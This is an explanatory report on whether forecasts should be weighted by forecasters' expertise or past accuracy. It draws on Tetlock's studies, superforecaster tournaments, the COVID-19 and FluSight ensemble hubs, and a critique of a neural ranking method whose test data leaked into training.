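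There is little evidence for including newspaper readers. The dilettantes were professionals with long careers in neighbouring fields, and the undergraduates did badly, so the study mainly shows that a specialist has no advantage over other political professionals. *Expert judgments of political riskiness* (Mumpower, Livingston and Lee, 1987) did find that undergraduates rated countries' political risk much as professional analysts did, but both groups could have been equally wrong.

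Specialists may have done no better partly because they expected too much change. Forecasters in general overestimated the probability of change, and LeCompte reports that specialists did this more than dilettantes. Knowing a country well makes it easier to imagine how its government might fall, and imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In one exercise on whether Canada would break up, Tetlock had experts divide the possible outcomes into detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. Across such exercises, imagining scenarios raised specialists' probabilities more than dilettantes'.

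Specialists may therefore know something extra even though their forecasts are only as accurate as those of non-specialists. If specialists consistently overpredict change, someone combining the forecasts could move theirs toward the status quo before averaging, and the adjusted forecasts might then be more accurate than those of non-specialists. Tetlock's comparison does not test this.

Forecasting skill did vary with thinking style. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, had better calibration and discrimination than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialties.

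Even so, giving foxes more weight would have done little to improve an aggregate forecast. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' extreme errors largely cancelled out, so their average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. In the Good Judgment Project, the fox-hedgehog scale did not significantly predict accuracy.

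### Accuracy in one area partly predicts accuracy in another

Atanasov and Himmelstein list how closely the experts' scores on different kinds of question were related in Tetlock's book.

| Scores compared | Calibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside and outside the specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |

People who forecast well in their specialty also tended to forecast well outside it. With at most 284 experts, each correlation has a margin of error of at least about 0.1, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

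These correlations understate how far skill transfers, because each score is partly luck. A measure's reliability is the correlation we would get between two separate measurements of the same people. The standard correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose, for illustration, that both calibration scores had a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation of 0.39 would then imply a true correlation of 0.39 / 0.6 = 0.65. For discrimination, the same reliability and an observed correlation of 0.31 would imply about 0.52. In the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found reliabilities of 0.67 for calibration and 0.74 for discrimination, which would give true correlations of 0.58 and 0.42. But those reliabilities come from different people answering different questions.

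The second row of the table is evidence against skill being completely general. Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, so the correlation of 0.53 between short-term and long-term calibration suggests a reliability of at least 0.53. If the specialty scores were about as reliable, the true correlation between calibration inside and outside the specialty would be at most 0.39 / 0.53 = 0.74. This ceiling is rough because the same surprise in one country could affect both short-term and long-term scores.

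Suppose that true skill inside the specialty has a correlation of 0.65 with true skill outside it, and that a record of 50 questions has a reliability of 0.6. A record of 50 questions outside the specialty then has a correlation of 0.65 × √0.6 = 0.50 with true skill inside it. A record inside the specialty reaches 0.50 after about 11 questions. Each question inside the specialty is therefore worth more than four outside it, but the outside questions are still quite useful for setting weights.

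Once a forecaster has answered 50 questions in the specialty, another 50 outside it only slightly improve the estimate of their skill, raising its correlation with true skill from 0.77 to 0.80. The outside record matters most for people who are new to a subject, which is common on forecasting platforms.

### Knowledge, credentials and fame

Knowledge tests and credentials don't predict accuracy very well, as we would expect if specialists have no general advantage. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected the correlations in this table. Positive numbers mean that people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

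| Measure | Forecasters | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political knowledge test | Good Judgment Project | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Political knowledge test | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 0.11 and 0.10 |
| Self-rated relevance of expertise | Tetlock's experts | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Advanced degree | Good Judgment Project | About 0 |
| Publication record | Forecasters of clinical trials | 0.00 |
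| Publication record | Another group of scientists | 0.15 |
| Reasoning tests | Good Judgment Project | 0.27 |

The figures for publication record use the h-index, which rises with the number of widely cited papers a scientist has written. In the clinical trial study, doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly worse than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, although the difference wasn't significant. The doctors knew more about the trial but may also have hoped for a good result.

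If skill and luck contribute equally after 90 questions, as assumed earlier for the Good Judgment Project, a test that correlates 0.2 with true skill is as informative as a record of about four questions. Allowing for noise in the accuracy scores might raise that to ten. Self-ratings for each question were no better, with a correlation of zero in the Good Judgment Project.

Among Tetlock's experts, fame had a correlation of 0.33 with overconfidence. Fame was measured by how often the experts advised policymakers, consulted, or gave interviews. Someone who picks forecasters by their public profile would therefore tend to pick overconfident ones.

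These correlations come from groups already selected for education. The Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree, and most of Tetlock's experts had doctorates. Having a doctorate can't explain much of the difference in accuracy within a group where nearly everyone has one. Atanasov and Himmelstein make the same point about intelligence, which would predict little in a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140. So credentials could still be useful for choosing whom to invite, even though they help little in weighting the forecasters who take part.

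### Where specialists do better

Tetlock also asked some forecasters about much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which countries' borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored all the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

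The groups were small. On nuclear weapons, 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists because of their professional work on the subject. Nine of the 34 counted as specialists on borders. Everyone answered at a rate of about one country per minute.

| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
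| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better than nonspecialists at forecasting nuclear weapons but no better at forecasting borders. Their advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell cases where an event will happen from cases where it won't. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for nonspecialists, so they weren't just more alarmed about their own subject.

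A plausible explanation is that specialist knowledge helps more in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons than in predicting border changes. A weapons programme takes years, needs reactors or centrifuges, and is within reach of only a few countries. Border changes often follow wars and political collapses, which experts on secession may not foresee any earlier than other people.

The nuclear result is less secure than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country and deadline as separate evidence, but the same countries appear at several deadlines. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers.

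Tetlock and colleagues also show how much one event can change the comparison. The nuclear specialists saw less risk of a nuclear war than the others did. None happened, so the specialists' Brier score on that question was 0.01 and the others' was 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, making the specialists look like the worse forecasters.

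Expertise also seems to help people build forecasting models. The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012) quotes the organizers of a tournament that compared statistical techniques for predicting political change around the world. They concluded that knowing the subject and the data led to more accurate forecasts, and that most techniques gave similar results among people with the same knowledge. This skill, choosing what to measure, may transfer differently from the skill of judging a probability.

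### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

The dilettantes in Tetlock's book were experts from other fields who hadn't been selected for forecasting skill. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had been, which made a more demanding comparison possible. The evidence doesn't support the best-known claim about the superforecasters themselves, reported by Penn Today, that they beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by about 30%.

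The figure became public through a leak to the columnist David Ignatius. Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten later compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on the same questions. The research consultancy Arb's 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, and the discussion beneath it describe several problems with how people have interpreted that study.

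The biggest problem is that the winning forecast came from an algorithm, All Surveys Logit, that drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It applied the project's usual recency rule, weights and extremizing. Arb's reviewers first repeated the usual claim about superforecasters, then corrected it after a reader objected. A representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

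The two sides also combined forecasts differently. The analysts' forecast was the price in a market that apparently had little trading. The Good Judgment Project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, but a plain average of the project's poll forecasts did notably worse. The 30% therefore seems to reflect mainly how the project combined its forecasts, and only partly who made them. That fits the project's early seasons, when its algorithm did much better than a plain average.

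Goldstein and colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing that it was the most accurate of the project's methods. This probably matters less, because they report that several other methods were within 2% of it.

It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their specialties. Analysts tend to specialize, but the tournament covered a wide range of subjects and let people choose their questions. A commenter on the Arb review gives the example of a Horn of Africa expert trying to predict the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have stuck to their own subjects, while others may have treated the market as a game. Outsiders can't check because much of the information about the market is classified.

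Arb's reviewers found few studies that properly compare generalist forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of research by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers gave a 40% probability that experts have a larger advantage in technical fields such as machine learning.

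### Superforecasters and domain experts on questions that resolved by 2025

A later tournament provides a more direct comparison. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence over four months in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, which rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

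By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

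The median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining people therefore mattered much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. As in Tetlock's book, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules.

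The experts did better on AI. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that were better than most people expected. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
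| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts were less so. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the other group's 2.3% gives 0.95, so weighting the experts more heavily would still have left the aggregate badly wrong.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

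The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and they were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. This pattern may reflect experts' optimism about their own fields more than special insight into AI. The four AI results also share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Giving AI experts somewhat more weight on technical AI questions would be reasonable, but there are too few results to determine how much.

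Weighting participants by their accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions would make little difference to the average estimates on its long-term questions. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks, so accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates on average.

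## Recent and local accuracy in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasts can be checked every week in every state, which makes it possible to weight forecasters by their recent and local accuracy. Nobody could weight Tetlock's experts by recent accuracy because many of his questions took years to resolve. The largest collection of epidemic forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, more than 90 teams had submitted 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. The teams forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, and nearly all covered all 50 states. Each Monday the organizers combined the submissions into one forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications.

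Teams gave 7 percentiles for each case forecast and 23 for each death forecast. The organizers scored each percentile by its distance from the outcome, with a heavier penalty when the outcome fell on the side the team considered less likely. Suppose a team's 97.5th percentile for a state is 500 deaths. If the state reports 400, the penalty is 2 × 0.025 × 100 = 5. If it reports 600, the penalty is 2 × 0.975 × 100 = 195. The weighted interval score is the average penalty over all the percentiles, so lower is better. A narrow range helps only if the outcome falls inside it.

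Teams skipped some weeks and places, so the organizers compared each pair of models on the forecasts they had in common and combined the results into a relative score. A baseline that repeats last week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes, has a relative score of 1.

### The organizers' choices

The first ensemble was a plain average of the submissions at each percentile. It was occasionally far off because a software error or data glitch could produce a forecast many times too high. In July 2020 the organizers switched to the median, which a few extreme forecasts can't move far.

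They then tested whether weights could do better. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, give the formula:

weight of model m = exp(−θ × rₘ) / Σ exp(−θ × rⱼ)

Here rₘ is the model's relative score over recent weeks, and the sum runs over all the models in the ensemble. The number θ sets how strongly the weights favour models with good records. Suppose three models have relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With θ = 0 they get equal weights. With θ = 5 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with θ = 10 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Each week the organizers chose the θ that would have given the best combined forecasts over the recent weeks. Estimating one number instead of a separate weight for each model limits the estimation error that hurts weighted averages of economists' forecasts.

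The ensembles then used these weights to take a weighted mean or weighted median of the models' forecasts. The weighted median is the lowest forecast for which the models at or below it hold at least half the total weight. If one model has more than half the weight, the weighted median is essentially that model's forecast.

Ray and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks, as well as the full history. The 8- and 12-week windows seemed slightly better. The team chose 12 weeks and the ten models with the best recent scores.

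### Better for deaths, worse for cases

Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021. They fixed the methods on 3 May 2021 and tested them on forecasts made from then until March 2022. The weights in both periods used only the data available at the time. This matters because states often revised their counts, and a revision can change which model looks best.

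In the development period, the weighted ensembles beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. In the later test they still did better for deaths, where the weighted median beat the plain median in nearly every week. For cases they did much worse, with average scores worse than the plain median's by about 2,000 for the weighted mean and about 2,400 for the weighted median. These scores are in numbers of cases, so a few bad weeks in very large waves probably account for most of the gap.

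Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so a turn in case counts gives early warning of a turn in deaths. Cases have no similar early signal. Two models, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, were consistently good at forecasting deaths, and the weighting method identified them. For cases, weighting worked well for months while a strong model, LNQ-ens1, was available. Its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, just before the Delta wave.

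Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that LNQ-ens1 outperformed all the other case forecasts on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers set the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's performance. The result may support weighting by recent accuracy, though it is impossible to tell how much the weights contributed, and the model was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

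### How weights go out of date

After LNQ-ens1 left, the weights for cases shifted to Karlen-pypm. In July 2021 it was the only model in the hub to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a large margin. It then kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. Its weight had already risen when it made its worst forecasts. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

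Suppose weekly cases run 100, 150, 225 and then fall to 150. One model extends the latest growth rate and another repeats the latest number. The growth model correctly forecasts 225 for the third week, while the no-change model misses by 75. Weights based on that week strongly favour the growth model. For the fourth week, the growth model forecasts 338 and misses by 188, while the no-change model misses by 75. The plain average of the two misses by 131, less than a forecast that strongly favours the growth model.

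The growth model really was better during the rise, so estimating its skill in that phase more precisely would only have increased its weight at the peak. This problem therefore differs from the estimation error in the economists' weights, though the delay in scoring worsens both.

Ray and colleagues examined 159 local peaks in cases and 146 in deaths. For case forecasts made the week before a peak, the weighted methods were better than the plain median for the peak week but much worse for the weeks after it. For deaths, the weighted methods and the median were about equally good.

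They also calculated the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight. These changed a lot from week to week, which suggests that past weights are a poor guide to future ones. But the best weights for a single week also depend on that week's luck, so these swings probably exaggerate how quickly the models' skill changed.

In January 2022 the researchers tested limits on the weight of any one model. For cases, a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the scores, mostly near peaks. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or more made little difference. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3, which prevents any single model from determining the weighted median. However, the researchers had chosen that limit using the same waves in which the problem had appeared.

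By then the hub was using the weights for deaths that it had adopted in November 2021, and the CDC had stopped publishing case forecasts in December. Lopez and colleagues report that the ensemble's 95% ranges had contained the outcome less than half the time during the growth phases of three waves. The hub's weighted ensemble for cases, which it had run since February 2021, did no better than the plain median.

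Weights that depend on the phase of the epidemic might avoid the problem. Ray and colleagues consider this the most promising approach for models with records covering several waves. The weights would be question-specific, giving the growth model more weight during a rise and less near a peak. Lopez and colleagues found that most models' skill varied between phases, but they identified the phases afterwards. A forecaster has to estimate the current phase from incomplete data, and the errors in that estimate are likely to be largest at turning points, where the weights matter most.

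### Whether accuracy carries over between states

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 28 models that forecast COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks in 55 places. Every model was the best on some forecasts, and most did well in some states and badly in others. Only the hub's ensemble beat the baseline everywhere. It ranked in the top half of models on more than 75% of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model.

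Luck explains some of that variation, but some models stayed accurate. UMass-MechBayes was among the three most accurate models in three of the four pandemic phases the study compared. Its relative score over the whole period was 0.63, close to the ensemble's 0.61.

The accuracy of case forecasts also varied between states. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state. Neither evaluation tested whether a model that had been unusually accurate in one state stayed unusually accurate there, which weighting models separately for each state would rely on.

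Separate weights for each state are also based on far less data. Over a 12-week window, a weight shared by all 50 states uses 600 combinations of state and week, whereas a weight for one state uses 12. Neighbouring states have similar epidemics, so the shared weight doesn't have 50 times as much information, but it still has much more. For forecasts four weeks ahead, only nine of the 12 weeks would have a score by the time the organizers set the weights.

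Ray and colleagues tried separate weights for groups of locations and found no substantial gain. Separate weights for each forecast horizon helped slightly at one and two weeks ahead and hurt slightly at three and four, where fewer forecasts had scores. Separate weights for each percentile made the forecasts worse and their ranges too narrow.

Cooke's Classical Model gave more encouraging results. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (2022), Colonna, Nane, Cooke and colleagues treated 22 models as experts and gave each one a weight in each of 49 states. They used forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead during 2021. A statistical test of calibration rejected the CDC's median ensemble in 12 states and the weighted ensemble in none. However, the median ensemble had the better typical score when calibration was multiplied by information, at 0.32 against 0.21.

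This comparison was in-sample, because each state's weights came from the same weeks used to evaluate them. With only about 32 scored weeks per state and 22 models to choose from, in-sample evaluation must account for some of the good calibration.

### The European hub

A similar hub began collecting forecasts for 32 European countries in March 2021. Ray and colleagues applied their methods there unchanged, and the weighted ensembles did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. This may be partly because about half of the European models covered only a few countries. In many countries, only a few of the ten selected models had submitted a forecast.

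In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler method that weights each model by the inverse of its relative score. The table shows each ensemble's score divided by the baseline's, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Plain median | Weighted median | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
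| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Weighting substantially improved the mean forecast of deaths one week ahead, probably by reducing the influence of a few models with extreme forecasts. The median limited their influence without weights, and weighting the median did not help at any horizon.

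In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested local weights directly on 52 weeks of European data from Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. For each country they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models that had performed best over the previous four weeks, and combined them with equal weights or with weights based on their scores. On average, these combinations performed about as well as the plain median of all the models. Selection helped in some countries and hurt in others, which the researchers attribute partly to chance. For deaths it hurt more often than it helped, unlike in the US hub.

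The four-week window may explain some of this. The researchers scored forecasts one and two weeks ahead, so each model's local record had about seven scores. A longer window would have been less noisy but slower to react, and they didn't search for the best length, to avoid fitting it to known outcomes.

The number of models in an ensemble mattered more than choosing good models. When Becker and colleagues formed ensembles from every eligible combination of models, accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, and more slowly after that. Mixing different types of model had no clear effect.

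### Influenza seasons up to 2025

The CDC also runs FluSight, a similar project in which about 30 teams forecast hospital admissions for influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied Ray and colleagues' formula to three seasons, with the limit of 0.3 on any model's weight. They used one set of weights for the national forecasts and another for all the states together. The table shows the weighted median's score divided by the plain median's, so a number below 1 means the weighted median scored better.

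| Forecasts and training window | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| National, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| National, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| States, 2 weeks | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| States, 4 weeks | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| States, 6 weeks | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Including the weighted means, weighting won 23 of the 36 comparisons, but the best version kept changing. The weighted mean with a two-week window had the best national score in 2024–25, 20% better than the plain median's, but in 2022–23 its score was 2.3 times the plain median's.

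Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25 with its several peaks, and that longer windows suit steadier seasons. This is plausible, but nobody knows in advance which kind of season is coming.

For the states, the two-week window beat the plain median in all three seasons, with either a weighted median or a weighted mean. This is the best evidence for recent-accuracy weights in the influenza data. Still, with six versions and only three seasons, one or two could easily win every time by luck. As of April 2026, FluSight still used the plain median, and Frutos and colleagues recommend keeping it until a weighted method wins more consistently.

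The weights also have to start again each autumn. Frutos and colleagues couldn't use one season's scores to set the next season's weights because the set of models changed from year to year, so they needed six weeks of new forecasts before they could compare the methods. Even a model that returns may have changed. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes one that ranked 24th of 27 on its average score in 2023–24 and first of 36 the next season, after its developers improved the algorithm and the training data. On the relative score it rose less, from 20th to 11th. Weights based on its 2023–24 scores would have given it very little influence in a season when it was one of the better models.

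## A neural network that ranks forecasters for each question

The COVID-19 hubs mostly weighted models by their recent scores and used the same weights for every state. Geopolitical questions are more varied, so weights that suit one question may not suit the next. Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, tried to rank forecasters separately for each question, using a neural network and data from the first year of the Good Judgment Project.

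They argue that weighting forecasters by past accuracy is too simple, because a single number per person can't show how skilled that person is in a particular context. Someone who understands Russian military operations in Ukraine may have no special skill on questions about other regions, political regimes or types of event. They add that geopolitical events have many hidden causes, so even relevant expertise is an imperfect guide to accuracy.

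That last point partly weakens their case. The more hidden causes matter, the smaller a specialist's advantage on any one question, and the more questions it takes to identify the specialists. Nebbione and colleagues did not measure how far skill transfers between topics. Tetlock's experts who forecast well in their specialty tended to forecast well outside it too, so a single weight per forecaster probably loses some information about skill, but far from all of it.

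### How the ranking works

A neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, but the number of people who answer a question varies. It also needs a lot of training data, and the project's first year had only about a hundred questions. Nebbione and colleagues tried to solve both problems by having the network compare two forecasts at a time. The number of inputs is then fixed, and there are far more pairs of forecasts to train on than questions.

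They first sorted the questions into topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. A group containing "nuclear", "peninsula", "dictatorship" and "DMZ", for example, would probably be a topic about North Korea. They started with many topics and cut the number until the groups hardly overlapped, which left six. They then described each question by six numbers, the share of its words that came from each topic. Six topics are too few to separate all the regions, regimes and event types in their argument.

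The network has two identical branches. Each takes one of the two forecasts being compared, information about who made it and when, the forecaster's confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, and the question's six topic numbers. Further layers combine the branches' outputs to estimate the probability that the first forecast is closer to the truth than the second.

The network compares every pair of forecasts on a question that come from different people. If Mᵢⱼ is the number of times it favours person i's forecast over person j's, then

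i's share against j = Mᵢⱼ / (Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ)

Suppose A made two forecasts on the treaty question and B made three, which gives six comparisons. If the network favours A in four of them, A's share against B is 0.67 and B's share against A is 0.33. If A's share against C is 0.80 and C's share against B is 0.60, the shares add up to 1.47 for A, 0.80 for C and 0.73 for B, so the ranking is A, C, B. Finding the order that conflicts least with all the comparisons is impractical for a large crowd. Ranking people by their totals is a shortcut, and the resulting order conflicts with the comparisons at most five times as much as the best possible order.

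The aggregate is the plain average of the latest forecasts from the top-ranked people. If the cutoff is the top two thirds, the aggregate for the treaty question is the average of A's 0.9 and C's 0.6, or 0.75. Each person therefore gets a weight of 1 or 0, which can change between questions because someone near the top on one may be near the bottom on another.

### The results on 54 questions

The first year had 101 questions, averaging about 1,440 forecasts each. Nebbione and colleagues trained the network on 5 million pairs and tested it on the 54 questions in the later half of the year. On average, it identified the better of two forecasts more than 80% of the time.

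They then compared a crowd of the people the network ranked highest with a crowd of the same percentage of people chosen by past Brier scores. The network's crowd had the better Brier score at every cutoff short of including everyone, and its lead grew as the cutoff became stricter. Choosing by past accuracy also beat the plain average of the whole crowd.

Nebbione and colleagues published these scores in a bar chart, without a significance test. Their benchmark was also weaker than the project's formula, which discards old forecasts, gives forecasters graded weights and extremizes the result.

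### The test questions were in the training data

Nebbione and colleagues meant to draw the 5 million training pairs from the first 50 questions. They disclose in a footnote that, because of a bug, the pairs came from all the first-year questions, including the test questions. If the draw was even, about 2.7 million pairs came from the 54 test questions, or about 50,000 per question. Each pair was labelled with the forecast that turned out to be closer to the truth.

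The footnote adds, without giving a reason, that the bug does not affect the evaluation of the crowd's performance. The bug could affect it, though, because the same network ranks the people whose forecasts go into the crowd's average. If the network learned during training how a test question resolved, it could give the highest ranks to the people whose forecasts were closest to that answer.

The network could do this without storing individual pairs. The six topic numbers come from a question's text and description, so their combination is probably almost unique to each question. If an event didn't happen, the lower forecast is the better one in every training pair for that question. The network only has to learn to pick the lower forecast for that combination.

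Suppose ten people forecast an event that doesn't happen, and their probabilities are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. A network that has learned the answer ranks the forecasters from lowest probability to highest.

| Forecasts in the average | Aggregate | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 0.31 | 0.097 |
| Top five | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Top two | 0.035 | 0.001 |

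The aggregate improves as the cutoff gets stricter, even though the ranking contains no information about anyone's skill. Nebbione and colleagues found the same pattern. Real skill could also produce it, so the pattern can't show how much of the network's lead came from the leak.

Training the network for longer kept raising its accuracy on the training pairs but slightly lowered its accuracy on the test questions. This is slight evidence that the network was not mostly memorizing answers, since more training should then have helped on the test questions too. However, the researchers responded by keeping the version from after one pass through the data, so they used the test questions to choose a setting.

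Even with the bug fixed, the network could still have been trained on information from after some test questions had closed. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists the opening and closing dates of the project's questions. If the test questions are the last 54 from the first year, the earliest of them opened on 19 December 2011, when only 24 of the 48 earlier questions had closed. One of the earlier questions, on whether a foreign force would attack Iran, stayed open until the end of August 2012. By then 39 of the 54 test questions had closed, so a network trained on its answer would be using information that was not available while those 39 were open.

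The daily aggregates may have a similar problem. Nebbione and colleagues describe building one ranking per question by comparing all its forecasts. They don't say whether they excluded later forecasts when computing an earlier day's aggregate. If they included them, the ranking used in a question's first week could depend on forecasts from its last week.

### Millions of pairs but only 101 outcomes

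Nebbione and colleagues expected the pairs to provide enough data to train a network that would work on new questions. But the pairs from one question all depend on the same outcome, so they aren't independent training examples. In the treaty example, the three forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 make three pairs. If the countries sign, the higher forecast is better in all three pairs, and if they don't, the lower one is.

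A question with 1,440 forecasts has about a million pairs:

1,440 × 1,439 / 2 ≈ 1.04 million

The 1,440 Brier scores determine the winner of every pair, so the pairs add no information beyond the scores. The extra examples can help a network learn how to compare two numbers, but not what kinds of event happen or which people are good at a topic, because learning those depends on the number of resolved questions.

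Counting pairs also makes the result look far more precise than it is. The 54 test questions have about 56 million pairs. If those were independent, the standard error of an 80% success rate would be about 0.005 percentage points. But if the network tends to be right on nearly all of a question's pairs or wrong on nearly all of them, there are really only 54 observations, and the standard error is

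√(0.8 × 0.2 / 54) = 0.054

or about 5 percentage points. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and is probably much closer to 5.

The shortage is worse for individual topics. If the 101 questions were spread evenly over six topics, each topic would have about 17. If the difference between two people's scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the standard error of their average difference over 17 questions is 0.2/√17 = 0.05, more than twice the example's true gap of 0.02. With only the 48 earlier questions, each topic would have eight and the standard error would be 0.07.

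Some questions were also near-copies of each other. Moore and colleagues' list includes a question on whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, which resolved no, and another on whether it would do so before April 2012, which resolved yes. Two others covered whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South China Sea or East China Sea. The one for late 2011 resolved yes and the one for 2012 resolved no. In each pair, anyone who learned from the earlier question that high or low forecasts were better would have been wrong on the later one.

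### Learning who is skilled or learning the answers

Even without a leak, a network that receives the forecasts themselves can do well without knowing anything about the people who made them. An 80% success rate is too high for skill alone to explain. When two forecasters' true scores differ by 0.02, the better one beats the other on any one question only about 54% of the time. With a gap of 0.10, which is very large, the figure would be about 69%. Reaching 80% would take a gap of about 0.17, and most pairs of forecasters are much closer than that.

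The network must therefore have relied heavily on other information, and the most useful is the forecast itself. Many of the project's questions asked whether something dramatic would happen before a deadline, and usually it didn't. Of the last 54 questions on Moore and colleagues' list, 42 stayed open until their deadline, which almost always means the event hadn't happened. Two others resolved no because Russia's 2012 presidential election didn't need a run-off and Amr Moussa didn't win Egypt's.

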